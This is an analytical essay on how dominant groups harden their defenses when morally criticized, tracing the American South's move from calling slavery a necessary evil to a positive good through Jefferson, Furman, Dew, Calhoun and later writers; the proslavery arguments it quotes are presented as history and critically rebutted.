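# How Ruling Groups Harden Their Beliefs Under Moral Criticism

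## What it means for a ruling group's beliefs to harden

In the early United States, prominent white Southerners often conceded that slavery was an evil but saw no safe way to end it. According to The American Conservative, John Taylor and John Randolph admitted this reluctantly, while the later writers William Gilmore Simms and Beverley Tucker defended slavery as a positive good. The politician John C. Calhoun also held that view, and according to The New York Review of Books, his theory was used to justify secession after his death.

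The South is the best-known case of a wider pattern that historians, psychologists and political scientists all study. A dominant group is one that holds power over another group and gains from that power. When such a group is told that what it does is wrong, it sometimes reforms and sometimes defends its conduct more strongly than before.

Hardening, the second outcome, is a change after criticism toward a fuller, prouder or more strictly enforced defense of the criticized practice. A fuller defense has more arguments and covers more objections. A prouder defense moves from excusing the practice toward praising it. Southern defenders of slavery, for example, moved from a necessary-evil defense (slavery is regrettable, but nobody can safely end it now) to a positive-good defense (slavery is right and benefits the people under it). Stricter enforcement means that a member of the group faces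 heavier penalties for expressing doubt.

Under this definition, a group has hardened if its defense grew after criticism, even if it grew for reasons unrelated to the critics. Moral criticism, the charge that a practice is wrong, is narrower than pressure. A blockade or a revolt may express the same charge, but it also gives the group something quite different to worry about.

Critics want reform, in which the group ends the practice or changes it so much that the charge no longer applies. In a partial concession, the group gives up a lesser part of the practice to keep the main part, for example by banning the cruelest punishment while keeping the power to punish. Evasion leaves the charge unanswered, as when spokesmen rename the practice, blame earlier generations for it, or promise an inquiry. Silence is the hardest response to interpret because a group may keep quiet when it feels safe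 or when it feels ashamed. A government can also combine several responses. It both concedes and hardens if it bans the whip and, in the same year, publishes a catechism on the blessings of slavery.

### Doctrine, law, private opinion and conduct

A ruling group's published doctrine, laws, private opinions and conduct can each change without the others, so whether the group has hardened depends on which of these one examines. Published doctrine is what its writers, preachers and politicians tell the public. Law covers the statutes that protect the practice and those that punish dissent from it. Private opinion is what members believe when nobody will hold them to it. Conduct is how they treat the people under them, including the hours they demand, the punishments they give and how many people they let go.

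On a hypothetical island, a hundred landowning families do not let their tenants leave the estates. Clergy on the mainland begin to preach that this is a sin.

| Level | Before the sermons | Twenty years later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published doctrine | Pamphlets call the bond a regrettable inheritance | Pamphlets call it a blessing to the tenants |
| Law | Anyone may argue against it | Arguing against it costs a year's rent |
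| Private opinion | 20 of 100 heads of family think it wrong | 55 of 100 think it wrong |
| Conduct | Tenants owe six days' labor a week | Tenants owe five |

The sermons persuaded 35 families. They also alarmed the ten richest, who own the printing press, run the assembly and have the most to lose in income, safety, status or way of life if the practice ends. The ten paid for the new pamphlets and passed the fine. The 55 doubters now keep quiet or repeat the pamphlets at dinner, so each hears only the pamphlets from his neighbors and thinks he is alone in doubting. The sixth day of labor was dropped because tenants had begun slipping away by boat, not for reasons of conscience. A historian who had only the pamphlets and the statute book would conclude that the island's beliefs had hardened, while one who had only the diaries would conclude that they had softened.

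Real historians are usually nearer the first position, because people print doctrine to be read and tend to keep their doubts to themselves. For the South, historians at least have letters. Faust (1979), in *A Southern Stewardship*, found little evidence that slaveholders wrote in defense of slavery to quiet their own guilt or to win over whites who owned no slaves, as earlier scholars had plausibly supposed. She also noted that planters' personal papers contain few pangs of conscience. Planters could have hidden their doubts from correspondents too, so this doesn't settle what they believed, but it does count against assuming that people who defend a doctrine loudly must feel guilty about it.

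### Why an unchallenged order can do without a theory

Max Weber, the German sociologist, thought that people who are well off want more than their good fortune. They want to believe that they have earned it, and that those with less have got what they were due. Religion supplied the belief, in his account. A theodicy is in the first place an explanation of why a just God permits evil, and Weber, as the lecture notes *The Cultural Meaning of Religion II* (1999) summarize him, asked how religions provide one for the fortunate as well as for the unfortunate. He called the need "very general", in a phrase that the essay *The Social and the Psychological in Weber's Theory of Religions* picks out. (Psychologists later described a related discomfort, cognitive dissonance, at a clash between conduct and belief.)

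A need that general is always there, though, so it can't by itself explain why a group's tone changes in one decade and not another. It also doesn't require a treatise, since prayers, proverbs and table manners may satisfy it for centuries.

In *Conservatism*, a study completed in 1925, Karl Mannheim (1986), a Hungarian-born sociologist working in Heidelberg, distinguished conservatism from traditionalism. Traditionalism is the habit of clinging to old ways, which nearly everybody has to some degree, and its reactions are easy to predict, such as objecting to a new railway. Conservatism is a worked-out position with a history of its own, and it arises as a counter-movement once the people who want change have organized and begun to argue from principles. Mannheim thought conservatives would rather take the existing order for granted, and that they build a system only when an opponent with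 a system forces them to or when events are already beyond their control. The history of the word fits this timing. It got its political sense from Chateaubriand's periodical *Le Conservateur*, after the French Revolution, and Germans adopted it only in the 1830s.

Mannheim's best illustration is the idea of freedom. Liberals demanded that the state treat people as equals in politics and trade. Conservative writers in Germany misread this as a claim that people are in fact all alike, and they responded with a rival idea of freedom, in which each person or estate of the realm grows according to its own nature. The romantic writer Adam Müller could then argue that external equality was the opposite of freedom. Liberals had made the word "freedom" impossible to do without, so conservatives adopted it with a new meaning.

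He also noticed that as an old way of life decays, people who once lived it without thinking start making a deliberate effort to keep it up. So an elaborate doctrine, on the island or elsewhere, may be a sign that the habit behind it has weakened.

The American political scientist Samuel Huntington turned this into a general rule. Mannheim had tied conservatism to particular classes in a particular period, but Huntington (1957), in *Conservatism as an Ideology*, treated it as a set of arguments that the defenders of any established institutions take up when someone challenges the foundations. He was writing only about published doctrine, and set aside attitudes, parties and policies in his first footnote. He argued that Europe's aristocrats produced no conservative thought worth mentioning before 1789 because they had no need of it. The French Revolution provoked them to produce it, which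 even the Enlightenment critics of the mid-eighteenth century had not done.

The antebellum South, the slave states before the Civil War, was one of Huntington's four main cases. Southern political thought followed Jefferson until about 1830. But a man could be both a Jeffersonian and a slaveholder only as long as nobody used the Declaration of Independence to argue against slavery. Once somebody did, the slaveholder had to give up either his liberalism or his livelihood, and Huntington thought it inevitable that he would give up his liberalism. Huntington also allowed that defenders may have to accept change in secondary matters to save the fundamental ones.

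In this theory, a deeper challenge produces a stronger defense. If the critics share the group's basic values, the two sides argue over who is truer to them, but if the critics reject those values, the defenders need a new philosophy. Huntington's example of a mild case is the nineteenth-century demand for wider suffrage, which departed only partly from accepted values and met a weak conservative response. His own Southern case fits the theory badly. By his account, the critics used the Declaration, which Jeffersonian slaveholders professed to believe. The dispute should therefore have stayed within the shared creed, but the slaveholders abandoned that creed.

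The theory also doesn't fully explain pride. In a footnote, Huntington described an American in Europe who praises the United States as the land of freedom and equality until someone asks about the treatment of Black people in the South. The American then talks about the size of the problem, how slowly habits change and the tensions that haste would cause. The question has prompted a new justification, but it defends segregation as a necessary evil and comes nowhere near calling it good.

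The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard made a related objection in *Huntington on Conservatism* (1957). He agreed that conservatism is best understood as a defense of whatever exists, but he found that only some of Huntington's six articles of the conservative creed could be used to defend any order. The presumption in favor of settled government could support a monarchy or a republic. But a few members of an Israeli kibbutz who preached that people are unequal and hierarchy is inevitable would be radicals. That belief is close to the heart of a positive-good defense. So a challenge may explain when defenders start writing, but something else has to explain why they argue for inequality and hierarchy.

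Rothbard also thought such defenses irrational, a blind hostility to change. Huntington had the stronger argument on this point. In his reply, which accompanies Rothbard's comment, he pointed to the cold logic of Calhoun's *Disquisition on Government* and argued that people can hold to the status quo because they have reasoned about the alternatives. People can reason carefully even when they are rationalizing, that is, finding reasons that make conduct they want to continue appear right.

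Huntington picked his main cases because a conservative theory had appeared in them, so readers can't tell from his essay how often a ruling group met a fundamental challenge and simply gave way. Neither man discussed this limit on the essay as evidence.

### Showing that criticism was the cause

Huntington attributed the South's turn to both the abolitionists' arguments and the growth of Northern industry and population. He dated it by two events of 1831, William Lloyd Garrison's founding of the abolitionist newspaper *The Liberator* and Nat Turner's slave revolt in Virginia. Treating all of these as one combination of forces was enough for his purpose, but anyone who wants to know how moral criticism affects a ruling group has to separate its effect from those of the other forces.

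If criticism hardens a group's beliefs, the group's defense should change after the criticism reaches it, and faster than it was already changing. Showing this requires a dated series of sermons, speeches or statutes that begins well before the critics arrived. In 1831, for example, the antislavery newspaper The Liberator began publication and Nat Turner led a slave revolt, so timing alone can't separate their effects on slaveholders. Causation can also run the other way, since critics may speak out more because the defenders have become more brazen.

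Comparing the criticized group with a similar group that nobody criticized gives a better estimate of the critics' effect. Suppose two provinces have the same practice and critics attack it in only one. The share of sermons praising the practice rises from 20 to 60 percent in that province and from 20 to 45 percent in the other. Since the share rose 25 points without critics, the estimate of their effect is the remaining 15 points of the 40-point increase. This assumes that the two provinces would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If preachers in the second province read the same criticism in the newspapers, 15 is too low. If the critics chose their target because the practice was spreading fastest there, 15 is probably too high.

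That last worry is about profit. A group whose stake is growing has reason to defend it harder whether or not anyone objects, and Southern slaveholders' stake was growing. The essay *Unrestraint Begets Calamity* describes how the expulsion of Indians from Georgia and the Gulf states opened rich land in Alabama and Mississippi to cotton, and the slave economy spread with it. Evidence from years when cotton paid badly but the criticism continued would help separate the effect of profit from that of criticism.

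The same essay mentions that Quakers, Methodists and other antislavery Southerners were moving away as this happened. Departures can harden a group's beliefs even if nobody changes their mind. If 30 people in 100 oppose a practice and 20 of them leave, opposition falls from 30 percent to 12.5 percent.

Fear of revolt is harder to separate from the effect of moral criticism, because rulers often believe that critics cause revolts. If slaveholders harden their beliefs because they expect a pamphlet to start an uprising, the pamphlet has affected them through fear for their lives, and its accusation of wrongdoing may have had no effect. One way to check is to look at places where the pamphlets circulated but the ruling group had little reason to fear for its safety.

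The challenge may even be partly imaginary. Huntington complained that the self-described New Conservatives of the 1950s had no real domestic enemy and made threats out of abstract "isms". Schliesser (2023), in *Huntington, the woke, and Radicalization*, takes this to describe how some people become radicals, by inventing a mortal threat, connecting it with the institutions around them, and mobilizing in earnest. A group's beliefs could harden this way after hardly any criticism, so what the group heard, or thought it heard, matters as well as what the critics published.

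The wording of a defense gives some evidence of how criticism affected the defenders. When they answer their critics point by point, as the Germans Mannheim studied did over freedom, the critics have plainly shaped the text. But the defenders might have held their beliefs just as firmly without the criticism.

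## How the American South came to defend slavery as a good

### What Jefferson's generation conceded

Thomas Jefferson owned slaves all his adult life, but in *Query XVIII* of his *Notes on the State of Virginia* he described slavery as unremitting despotism by the masters and degrading submission by the slaves. He wrote that it spoiled the masters' children, who watched a parent rage at a slave and then behaved the same way toward smaller slaves. He thought it also made the masters idle, since nobody in a warm climate works if he can make someone else work for him. Jefferson thought that masters and slaves might one day change places, perhaps by God's doing, and wrote that God could not take the slaveholders' side. He hoped instead for a total emancipation to which the masters would consent.

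In *Query XIV*, Jefferson described an amendment to Virginia's legal code that would free all children born to slaves after it passed, but not slaves already alive. The state would pay to train these children in farming, arts or sciences. It would then send the women at eighteen and the men at twenty-one to found a colony, give them arms, tools, seeds and livestock, and bring in an equal number of white settlers to replace them.

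Jefferson thought it essential that freed slaves be sent away. He expected white prejudice, Black people's memories of injury and what he took to be natural differences between the races to cause a conflict that would end only when one race had exterminated the other. He also suspected that Black people were inferior in body and mind, but he advanced this "as a suspicion only" because a mistake would degrade a whole race.

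People who held this necessary-evil position admitted that slavery was wrong and accepted a duty to end it, but only once ending it was safe. They believed safety required moving the freed people out of the country, and slaveholders would decide when that had become possible. In his letter to John Holmes of April 22, 1820, written during the dispute over slavery in Missouri, Jefferson called slavery a "heavy reproach" and compared it to a wolf held by the ear, which one can neither hold nor safely let go. He wrote that he would give up the property without a second thought if emancipation and removal could go together. Yet he opposed letting Congress restrict the movement of slaves into new states. He argued that spreading them over more land would make them happier and would make emancipation easier because more people would share the burden.

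Jefferson knew how little the position had produced. Edward Coles, a younger Virginian who wanted to free his own slaves, had asked him to lead a campaign for emancipation. In his reply of August 25, 1814, Jefferson called it a mortal reproach that justice and love of country had produced "not a single effort" and, he feared, little serious willingness to act. As a new legislator, he had once seconded Colonel Bland's motion for moderate legal protections for slaves, and other members had denounced Bland as an enemy of his country. Jefferson had then put his hopes in the generation that grew up with the Revolution, but Coles was the first of them he had heard call for emancipation.

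Jefferson still declined. He said the work was for the young and that an old man could offer only prayers. He advised Coles to stay in Virginia, keep his slaves, feed and clothe them well, and argue for emancipation softly but steadily. Coles replied on September 26, 1814, that he would leave Virginia and free his slaves anyway.

Jefferson owned 607 people in his lifetime, according to Monticello, the museum at his plantation. He sold or gave away more than 100 of them. The museum reports that he freed seven men, about 1 percent, two while he lived and five in his will. George Washington had freed his slaves in his will. When Jefferson died in 1826, he owed more than $100,000. According to Monticello's *Jefferson and Slavery*, the people he still owned were sold to help pay the debt, and members of the same family went to different buyers. Jefferson had told Holmes that losing this property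 would be a trifle, but when he died, his estate could not have paid its creditors without selling the people he owned.

### Furman's Baptists in 1823

South Carolina's Baptists defended slavery with far less regret eight years before Nat Turner's revolt. In 1822, whites in Charleston believed they had discovered a plot for a slave uprising led by Denmark Vesey. Richard Furman, a Baptist minister, then wrote a public letter to the governor on behalf of the state's Baptist convention. Furman University's *Richard Furman's Exposition on Slavery* explains that he wanted to assure the state that Baptists supported slavery and to protect their preaching to slaves, which some frightened whites wanted to control more tightly.

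Furman, in *Exposition of the Views of the Baptists*, argued that the Bible establishes the right to hold slaves by rule and example. He cited Leviticus, where God tells the Israelites to buy foreigners as bondmen forever. He also argued that the apostles took masters and slaves into the same churches, told masters to be just and slaves to honor their masters, and required nobody to free anyone. He reasoned that the apostles, who were ready to die for God, would not have tolerated a moral evil in the Church, so slaveholding could not be one.

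Critics had called the golden rule an unanswerable argument against slavery. Furman replied that the rule requires a master only to treat his slaves as he could consistently wish to be treated if he were a slave himself *and remained one*. But the dispute was about whether anyone should remain a slave, so Furman was assuming what he needed to prove.

Furman did not fully defend slavery as a positive good. He wrote that slaves under a humane master could be tolerably happy, and as well off as the free poor in other countries or better off. He thought emancipation "at present" would harm both the slaves and the community. He also held that masters had no right to be cruel and that the government should restrain those who were. But he dropped the admission that slavery was wrong. In his view, a just master could now "rest satisfied", with nothing to make up for and no plan of emancipation to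 work on.

He was plainly answering critics, and he mentioned writers on politics, morals and religion, some of them highly respectable, who argued that the Bible opposed slavery. According to Wake Forest University's *Defending the Indefensible*, he also thought such writings made slaves rebel, so he saw the moral criticism and the danger of revolt as a single problem.

### Turner's revolt and the vote in Virginia

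In August 1831 Nat Turner led a slave revolt in Southampton County, Virginia. According to the Library of Virginia's *Nat Turner's Rebellion*, 57 whites died, many of them women and children, before militia and armed volunteers crushed the revolt, and white vigilantes killed dozens of slaves. The revolt lasted little more than a day, but Breen, in *Nat Turner's Revolt*, notes that no other slave revolt in the United States killed as many whites. Turner stayed at large for more than two months.

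In Virginia, the revolt first put abolition on the legislature's agenda. By December 1831, Governor John Floyd had committed himself to ending slavery in the state, according to *The January 1832 Debate on Slavery in Virginia*. Petitions for gradual abolition reached the House of Delegates, where William Goode moved to stop discussing them. Jefferson's grandson, Thomas Jefferson Randolph, countered with a plan for gradual emancipation. The Nat Turner Project, which has transcribed the House journal, records a vote of 116 to 7 to take the matter up.

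Randolph's plan resembled his grandfather's, except that the people to be freed would first work for hire to pay for their own deportation. He closed his speech by reading Jefferson's letter to Coles, according to the History News Network's *Another Thomas Jefferson Tried to Eliminate Slavery in Virginia*. Support for abolition came mainly from the west of the state, where there were few slaves, while opposition came mainly from the plantation counties of the east. Some easterners also called slavery an evil. In his *Speech to the House of Delegates*, Brodnax described its economic harm and proposed to eradicate it, beginning by sending Black people to colonies abroad.

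After two weeks of speeches, the delegates voted on January 25, 1832. The Nat Turner Project's *General Assembly Vote, January 25, 1832* and the project's second page for that day list how each man voted.

| Motion | For | Against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Postpone the question indefinitely (Witcher) | 60 | 71 | Lost |
| Declare laws for abolition expedient (Preston) | 58 | 73 | Lost |
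| Add a preamble on "great evils" and removal (Bryce) | 67 | 60 | Passed |
| Adopt the amended report: such laws inexpedient for the present | 65 | 58 | Passed |

Preston's motion would have passed if eight men had changed sides, though it would have freed nobody by itself. Bryce's preamble is better evidence of opinion. It committed the state to removing free Black people first, and left the removal of slaves until public opinion was clearer. A comparison of the two lists of names shows that 52 of Preston's supporters voted for it, along with 15 men who had just voted against him. Those 15, whose votes decided the outcome, would not act but did not want to vote for saying nothing either. Together, they and Preston's supporters made up 73 of the 131 delegates. Although Brodnax had talked of eradicating slavery, he voted to postpone the question and then against both Preston and Bryce.

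Five months after the revolt, the largest slave state still officially held that slavery was a necessary evil. But the preamble's wording had moved away from Jefferson's. It attributed the evils to "the condition of the coloured population", free and enslaved, and did not blame the masters. On February 27, the House voted 79 to 36 to advance harsher restrictions on slaves and free Black people, according to the Nat Turner Project.

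### Dew closes the way out

Thomas Dew, a professor at the College of William and Mary, published his *Review of the Debate in the Virginia Legislature* later that year (1832). Both sides in the House had kept open the possibility of sending Black people away someday, but Dew argued that deportation was utterly impracticable and that freeing slaves without deporting them would bring worse horrors than revolts. Population growth supported his claim about deportation. The country had almost 700,000 slaves in 1790 and about two million by 1830, according to Teaching American History's *Speech on Abolition Petitions*.

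Jefferson believed there was a duty to end slavery, but only if it could be done safely. Dew argued that without a safe way to do it, there was no such duty. Even if slavery had begun against God's law and was slowly ruining the nation, he argued, people who hastened that ruin by trying to end slavery would themselves be guilty. Dew was still defending slavery as a necessary evil, but without the promise that it would eventually end.

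People can accept a permanent necessity more easily if they don't think it is evil, and Dew next addressed the supposed evils of slavery one by one. He conceded that slavery was against the spirit of Christianity but found nothing in the Bible that required anyone to abolish it once it existed. He treated Jefferson's charge about the masters' children with great respect but rejected it, arguing that masters are sometimes kind and that a child who watches a kind master learns generosity. He added that Northern men who married Southern heiresses were harsher masters than Southerners, although by Jefferson's reasoning they should have been milder.

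Dew answered the charge that slavery weakens republics by citing Greece and Rome, where he said the love of liberty was strongest and slaves outnumbered the free. In the South, he wrote, Black people did all the menial work, so white men of every occupation could meet as equals. He claimed that slaves were merry and loved their masters, and that it would be cruel to disturb them with a wish for liberty that they could not comprehend. He played down the danger of revolt by arguing that Turner had been a lone fanatic and that some Southampton masters had armed their own slaves for defense.

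Most of his evidence was what every Southerner supposedly knew. His reply to Jefferson is also weaker than it looks, because Jefferson objected to what unchecked power does to people, and examples of kind masters don't show that such power does no harm.

Historians disagree about how to classify Dew's essay. Faust, in *A Southern Stewardship*, called it the first famous positive-good argument, but only a fledgling one, because Dew worked harder to discredit the alternatives than to praise slavery. Loveland, in *Proslavery Argument* (2020), reports that later historians see it as the culmination of the older, less affirmative phase, though Dew also recommended slavery as the preferred way to get efficient labor in the hot states of the lower South. John Patrick Daly, in *Proslavery Writing*, stresses Dew's economic argument that markets had produced slavery, so governments could not and should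 not abolish it. Dew argued that slavery had to stay because it was necessary and that nobody need be troubled by it because it was beneficial, and each reading emphasizes one of these arguments.

### Calhoun's speech of February 6, 1837

By 1837 abolitionists were sending Congress thousands of petitions, and its members were fighting over gag rules to keep them out. Senator John C. Calhoun opened his speech on February 6 of that year by asking the Senate's secretary to read aloud two petitions he had picked from the pile. Their moral language angered him. The petitioners called slavery sinful and odious, and he took this as preparation for a crusade. Although nobody had yet done more than write, he described it as a "deadly war" on the slaveholding states.

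Calhoun then rejected any concession. If the Senate received the petitions, he argued, someone would ask to refer them to a committee, the committee would have to deliberate, and the South would retreat step by step until it could no longer resist. He cited the previous session, when Senator James Buchanan had wanted only to receive the petitions and lay them aside. Calhoun had predicted that this position would not hold, and he now saw signs of a move toward a committee. Others proposed to defeat abolitionism through argument, but Calhoun answered that the House had tried that and the movement had since grown faster than ever.

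This evidence is thin, since the movement could have grown for other reasons, and Southern resistance may have caused some of the growth. Loveland notes that the gag rule persuaded Northerners that the South would trample on any right in order to preserve slavery. But Calhoun had a deeper reason to refuse debate. He argued that even the most certain right becomes doubtful once people admit that it is open to controversy, though he spent the rest of the speech debating the issue.

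John C. Calhoun had a theory of how moral criticism spreads. He argued that many Northerners already believed slavery was a sin but did not feel responsible for it. Once they came to think that the federal government had unlimited power, they would feel responsible and bound by conscience to act. Abolitionism would begin with fanatics, take hold in pulpits, schools and newspapers, and shape a generation taught to hate the South. The Union would then break, he warned, because "abolition and the Union cannot coexist."

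Calhoun only then turned to slavery itself, beginning with the old argument that it was necessary. He said that slavery, good or bad, was so interwoven with Southern society that destroying it would destroy the people. He immediately denied that he was admitting it was an evil, and claimed that it was good for both races.

To argue that slavery had benefited Black people, Calhoun claimed that they had never been so civilized in Africa. He also cited their rapid increase in numbers, which he called conclusive proof of their general happiness. Population growth shows at most that people lived long enough to raise children. Jefferson had noticed the same growth in *Query XIV* without drawing any such conclusion. Calhoun's argument about whites amounted to an answer to Jefferson, whom he didn't name. He claimed that slaveholding had not degraded them, that Southerners matched other Americans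 in virtue, intelligence and courage, and that they were poorer mainly because the federal government taxed them heavily and spent little in the South.

Calhoun then made his famous claim that where two races that differ in origin, color and intellect live together, the relation of master and slave is "a positive good". The claim is narrower than its reputation, because he did not say that slavery would be good everywhere.

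The comparison with free labor that followed had no such limit. He said that in every wealthy and civilized society, one part of the community had lived on the labor of another. He claimed that other societies did this by force, superstition or clever taxes, while the South did it directly and left the laborer a larger share than most countries did. He thus conceded most of the charge that slaveholders stole the slave's labor, and answered it by accusing everyone else of the same theft.

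John C. Calhoun asked his listeners to compare an old or sick slave, surrounded by family and friends and cared for by a kind master and mistress, with a pauper in a European poorhouse. He was comparing the best case of slavery with the worst case of free labor. He also assumed that the old slave still had his family around him, but many of the people sold to pay Jefferson's debts had been separated from theirs.

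Calhoun's main argument was political. He claimed that every advanced society had a conflict between labor and capital, and that slavery exempted the South from it, presumably because enslaved laborers were themselves capital and had no wages to bargain over and no vote. He concluded that Southern states were more stable than Northern ones, and predicted that the difference would grow over the next generation.

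Near the end, Calhoun returned to fear, warning that emancipation would not satisfy the abolitionists, who would go on to demand social and political equality. After that, he said, the races would change places, with Black people and their Northern allies as masters and whites as slaves. Jefferson had feared the same reversal, but unlike Calhoun, he thought the slaves would have justice on their side.

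The last complaint was that his fellow Southerners were too busy making money, and he doubted anything he said could wake them from their "fatal security". The positive-good defense was partly for Southerners who were not yet worried enough. Faust finds the same aim in other defenders, who did not expect to convert abolitionists and wrote, as one put it in 1843, to do good service "within our borders".

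### Scripture, mudsills, free labor and race

The abolitionist movement had come out of radical Northern churches, so its first charge was that slaveholding is a sin. Thornton Stringfellow, a Baptist minister in Virginia, answered with *Brief Examination of Scripture Testimony on the Institution of Slavery* (1841), which was, according to Daly, the best-selling proslavery tract of the era. It gave ministers a full catalog of biblical passages, compared with Furman's handful. Stringfellow argued that God blessed Abraham while he held slaves, that two of the Ten Commandments mention slaves, and that Jesus praised a slaveholding centurion and never condemned slavery. He also cited Paul's return of the runaway Onesimus to his master, a passage that ministers also used to defend the Fugitive Slave Law. He concluded that slavery was "full of mercy" and that abolitionists must have got their morals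 from somewhere other than the Bible. The quarrel over such readings helped split the large Protestant churches.

These passages would justify much more than Southern slavery. Leviticus permits the enslavement of foreigners of any color, and Roman masters owned people of many nations. To tie the argument to Africans, writers turned to Noah's curse on the son of Ham. They insisted on the literal text of the Bible, but Daly points out that the link between that story and Africans is a myth and does not appear in the literal text.

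Abolitionists also charged that slavery contradicted the equality on which the republic stood. James Henry Hammond of South Carolina answered in the Senate in 1858 that every society needs a class to do its menial work so that another class is free for progress and refinement. He claimed that the South had found a race suited to be the "very mud-sill of society" (quoted in Loveland). A mudsill is the lowest timber of a building. Hammond argued that the South could keep this class out of politics altogether. His argument extends Dew's point that Black labor made white men equal.

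Hammond also made a gentler defense. Southern writers liked to present the master as a steward to whom God had entrusted his slaves, and some maintained that slave labor cost more than free labor. In a passage quoted in *A Southern Stewardship*, Hammond advised masters to console themselves that what they lost was "gained to humanity". But in 1858 he praised Black people for their capacity to serve all the South's purposes. It is hard to see how slavery could be both a sacrifice for the masters and the foundation of their whole society.

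Defenders of slavery also had to answer the belief that hired labor was the humane alternative. In *The Hireling and the Slave* (1854), the poet William Grayson contrasted slaves, whom he portrayed as fed and protected, with Northern workers, who were free but could starve. George Fitzhugh of Virginia went further, boasting that he was the first to defend slavery in the abstract, as a good way to organize labor anywhere. In *Sociology for the South* (1854) and *Cannibals All!* (1857), as Loveland summarizes them, he argued that free labor produced class warfare and that factory owners discarded workers at whim, while masters had obligations to their slaves. He claimed the North would have to adopt some form of slavery for its immigrant workers or face chaos.

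George Fitzhugh was not the first to defend slavery as a good, according to Faust, who names several writers who had done so by the late 1830s. His contemporaries didn't much like him. George Frederick Holmes, a professor who corresponded with him, thought his work reckless and dangerous, and the planter Edmund Ruffin called his ideas foolish. The historian Eugene Genovese argues that Fitzhugh spelled out the logical outcome of the slaveholders' philosophy, but Faust considers him marginal to it. Both can be right, since members of a movement may dislike a writer who spells out where their beliefs lead. But his books are weak evidence of what most slaveholders believed.

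Josiah Nott of Mobile, Alabama, used science against the abolitionists' appeal to common humanity. In *Types of Mankind* he argued for polygenesis, the theory that human races descend from separate creations, and placed Black people outside the species *Homo sapiens*. Jefferson had wondered whether Black people were "originally a distinct race" and had warned that a conclusion about their abilities would require many observations, but Nott made their separate origin a doctrine.

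The Declaration of Independence contradicted nearly all these writers. They kept the word "freedom" but redefined it, much as German conservatives had done when they answered the liberals. William Gilmore Simms, the South Carolina novelist, held that a man is free when he occupies his proper place, and that the only real slave is someone forced into a position below what his intellect and morals merit. By this definition, a Black field hand could be free even while enslaved, and a Southern novelist could be a slave if his talent went unrecognized. In November 1860, Richard Furman's son James and three co-authors rejected the Declaration's creed outright. Their public letter, which urged whites without slaves to make common cause with slaveholders, called it a "false opinion" that every man is born free and equal, according to Furman University.

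### Where the arguments contradicted one another

The defenders never agreed on whether slavery would last. In Daly's account, most ministers and political economists saw it as a product of the market and a Christian school for Black people, and admitted that it would and even should pass away. A smaller group, which included the South Carolina theologian James Henley Thornwell, defended it as a permanent relation between superiors and inferiors. Calling slavery a school implied that Black people would one day leave it, which they never could if Nott was right about separate creation. Because many white Southerners praised slavery while still expecting it to end, Daly rejects the textbook version in which the whole South believed in a necessary evil before 1831 and a positive good afterward. He thinks the change was in the argument's moral certainty, its volume and its place in white Southerners'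 identity.

Nott's scientific account of the origin of races contradicted the ministers' biblical one. Genesis gives all people one ancestry, and even the story of Noah's curse makes Africans and Europeans cousins. Daly writes that Nott's fellow defenders of slavery didn't object to his white supremacy but were troubled by his rejection of the Bible's account. Faust plays down the conflict and quotes Nott's statement that all science "may be regarded as a revelation" from God. That statement shows that Nott wanted to stay on good terms with believers, but it doesn't reconcile the two accounts of creation.

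Fitzhugh argued that slavery was the best condition for laborers, which implied that white laborers should be enslaved too. This conflicted with Dew's promise to white Southerners that their color made them equals, so a politician who needed the votes of whites without slaves could not easily use both arguments. The two also disagreed about capitalism, since Fitzhugh defended slavery as a remedy for the free markets that Dew believed had produced it.

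Despite all this, E. N. Elliott printed Hammond and Stringfellow together in *Cotton Is King* (1860), an anthology of nearly 900 pages, and boasted that slavery's defenders all stood on substantially the same ground. In practice they did, since all of them thought Black people unfit for freedom at the time and wanted outsiders to leave slavery alone. Loveland suggests that hostility to abolitionists may have been the one constant in proslavery literature.

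That hostility also helped slavery's defenders deal with a contradiction. From Dew onward, they claimed both that slaves were the happiest people on earth and that freeing them would drench the country in blood. Dew argued that a contented slave becomes a murderer only when someone infuses "subtle and poisonous principles" into his mind. Calhoun likewise thought slavery would go on benefiting both races as long as abolitionists did not disturb it. By this reasoning, slaveholders could blame a revolt on slavery's critics and go on believing that their slaves were contented, even while treating an antislavery pamphlet as a threat to their lives.

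## Whether abolitionist criticism caused the Southern change

Southern politicians blamed abolitionists for slave revolts, and many historians have since held abolitionists responsible for the defense of slavery as a positive good. In the usual textbook account, white Southerners called slavery a necessary evil after the Revolution, then began calling it a positive good in response to abolitionist attacks that started around 1831. *I Own My Slaves, but They Also Own Me*, a review essay, says that every historian of the antebellum South knows this argument, but that historians have been reworking it since the 1960s. Cotton, revolts and religious revivals were also changing the South in those years, so white Southerners could have become prouder of slavery for reasons other than abolitionist criticism.

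### Old arguments and Northern ministers

The historian Larry Tise argued in 1987 that Southerners had invented very few of their arguments for slavery. He compared 91 defenses of slavery published between 1701 and 1865 and found much the same arguments whatever the date or place. British and West Indian writers had used them too, including the claim that slavery civilized Africans and made them Christians. Tise also traced the lives of 275 clergymen who defended slavery and concluded that the main influences on them came from outside the South. Many of the early defenders were New England ministers close to the Federalists, the conservative party of the early republic, who feared that ideas from the French Revolution would ruin American society. According to the University of Georgia Press summary of his book, *Proslavery*, ministers who moved south often brought the arguments with them.

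Tise counted as proslavery anyone who wanted slavery to continue for any reason, so his count includes Northern ministers who mainly objected to William Lloyd Garrison as a dangerous radical. Clergymen also published more than most people, and colonial America's colleges and presses were mostly in the North. A search for printed defenses would therefore turn up Northern ministers even if Southern planters had been saying the same things in conversation.

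Daly (2002), in *When Slavery Was Called Freedom*, agrees that a fading conservative elite, much of it Federalist, wrote most of the defenses of slavery published between 1790 and 1831, but he thinks these writers had little influence on what came later. They cared more about rank than about slavery. Theodore Parsons, a Harvard graduate who defended slavery in the 1770s, used the prospect of masses of freed slaves to argue that a well-ordered society needs degrees of authority. That argument was of little use to Southern revival preachers, who told ordinary farmers that each person's fate depended on his own moral effort.

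The age of an argument doesn't explain why people take it up. When a Massachusetts Puritan named Saffin printed many of the standard proslavery Bible passages in 1701, he was answering the judge Samuel Sewall, who had attacked slavery in print the year before. Tise found that most defenses of slavery in the British West Indies also appeared after somebody had attacked it. He also thought that the South had no proslavery ideology until abolitionists began mailing their literature there in 1835. If he is right, Southerners borrowed their arguments, but they used them in response to abolitionists.

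Critics also influenced which arguments defenders chose. According to Daly, Saffin gave little weight to two points that Southern ministers later repeated constantly: that Jesus never condemned slavery, and that Paul sent a runaway slave back to his master. Saffin did not have to answer abolitionists who demanded that Christians give up every sin, and he had no fugitive slave clause to defend.

### 1831 or 1835

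Daly disagrees with the textbooks mostly about what white Southerners believed. In *Proslavery Writing* he accepts, as other historians do, that the defense of slavery grew after 1831, but he doubts that Southerners were close to giving up slavery before then.

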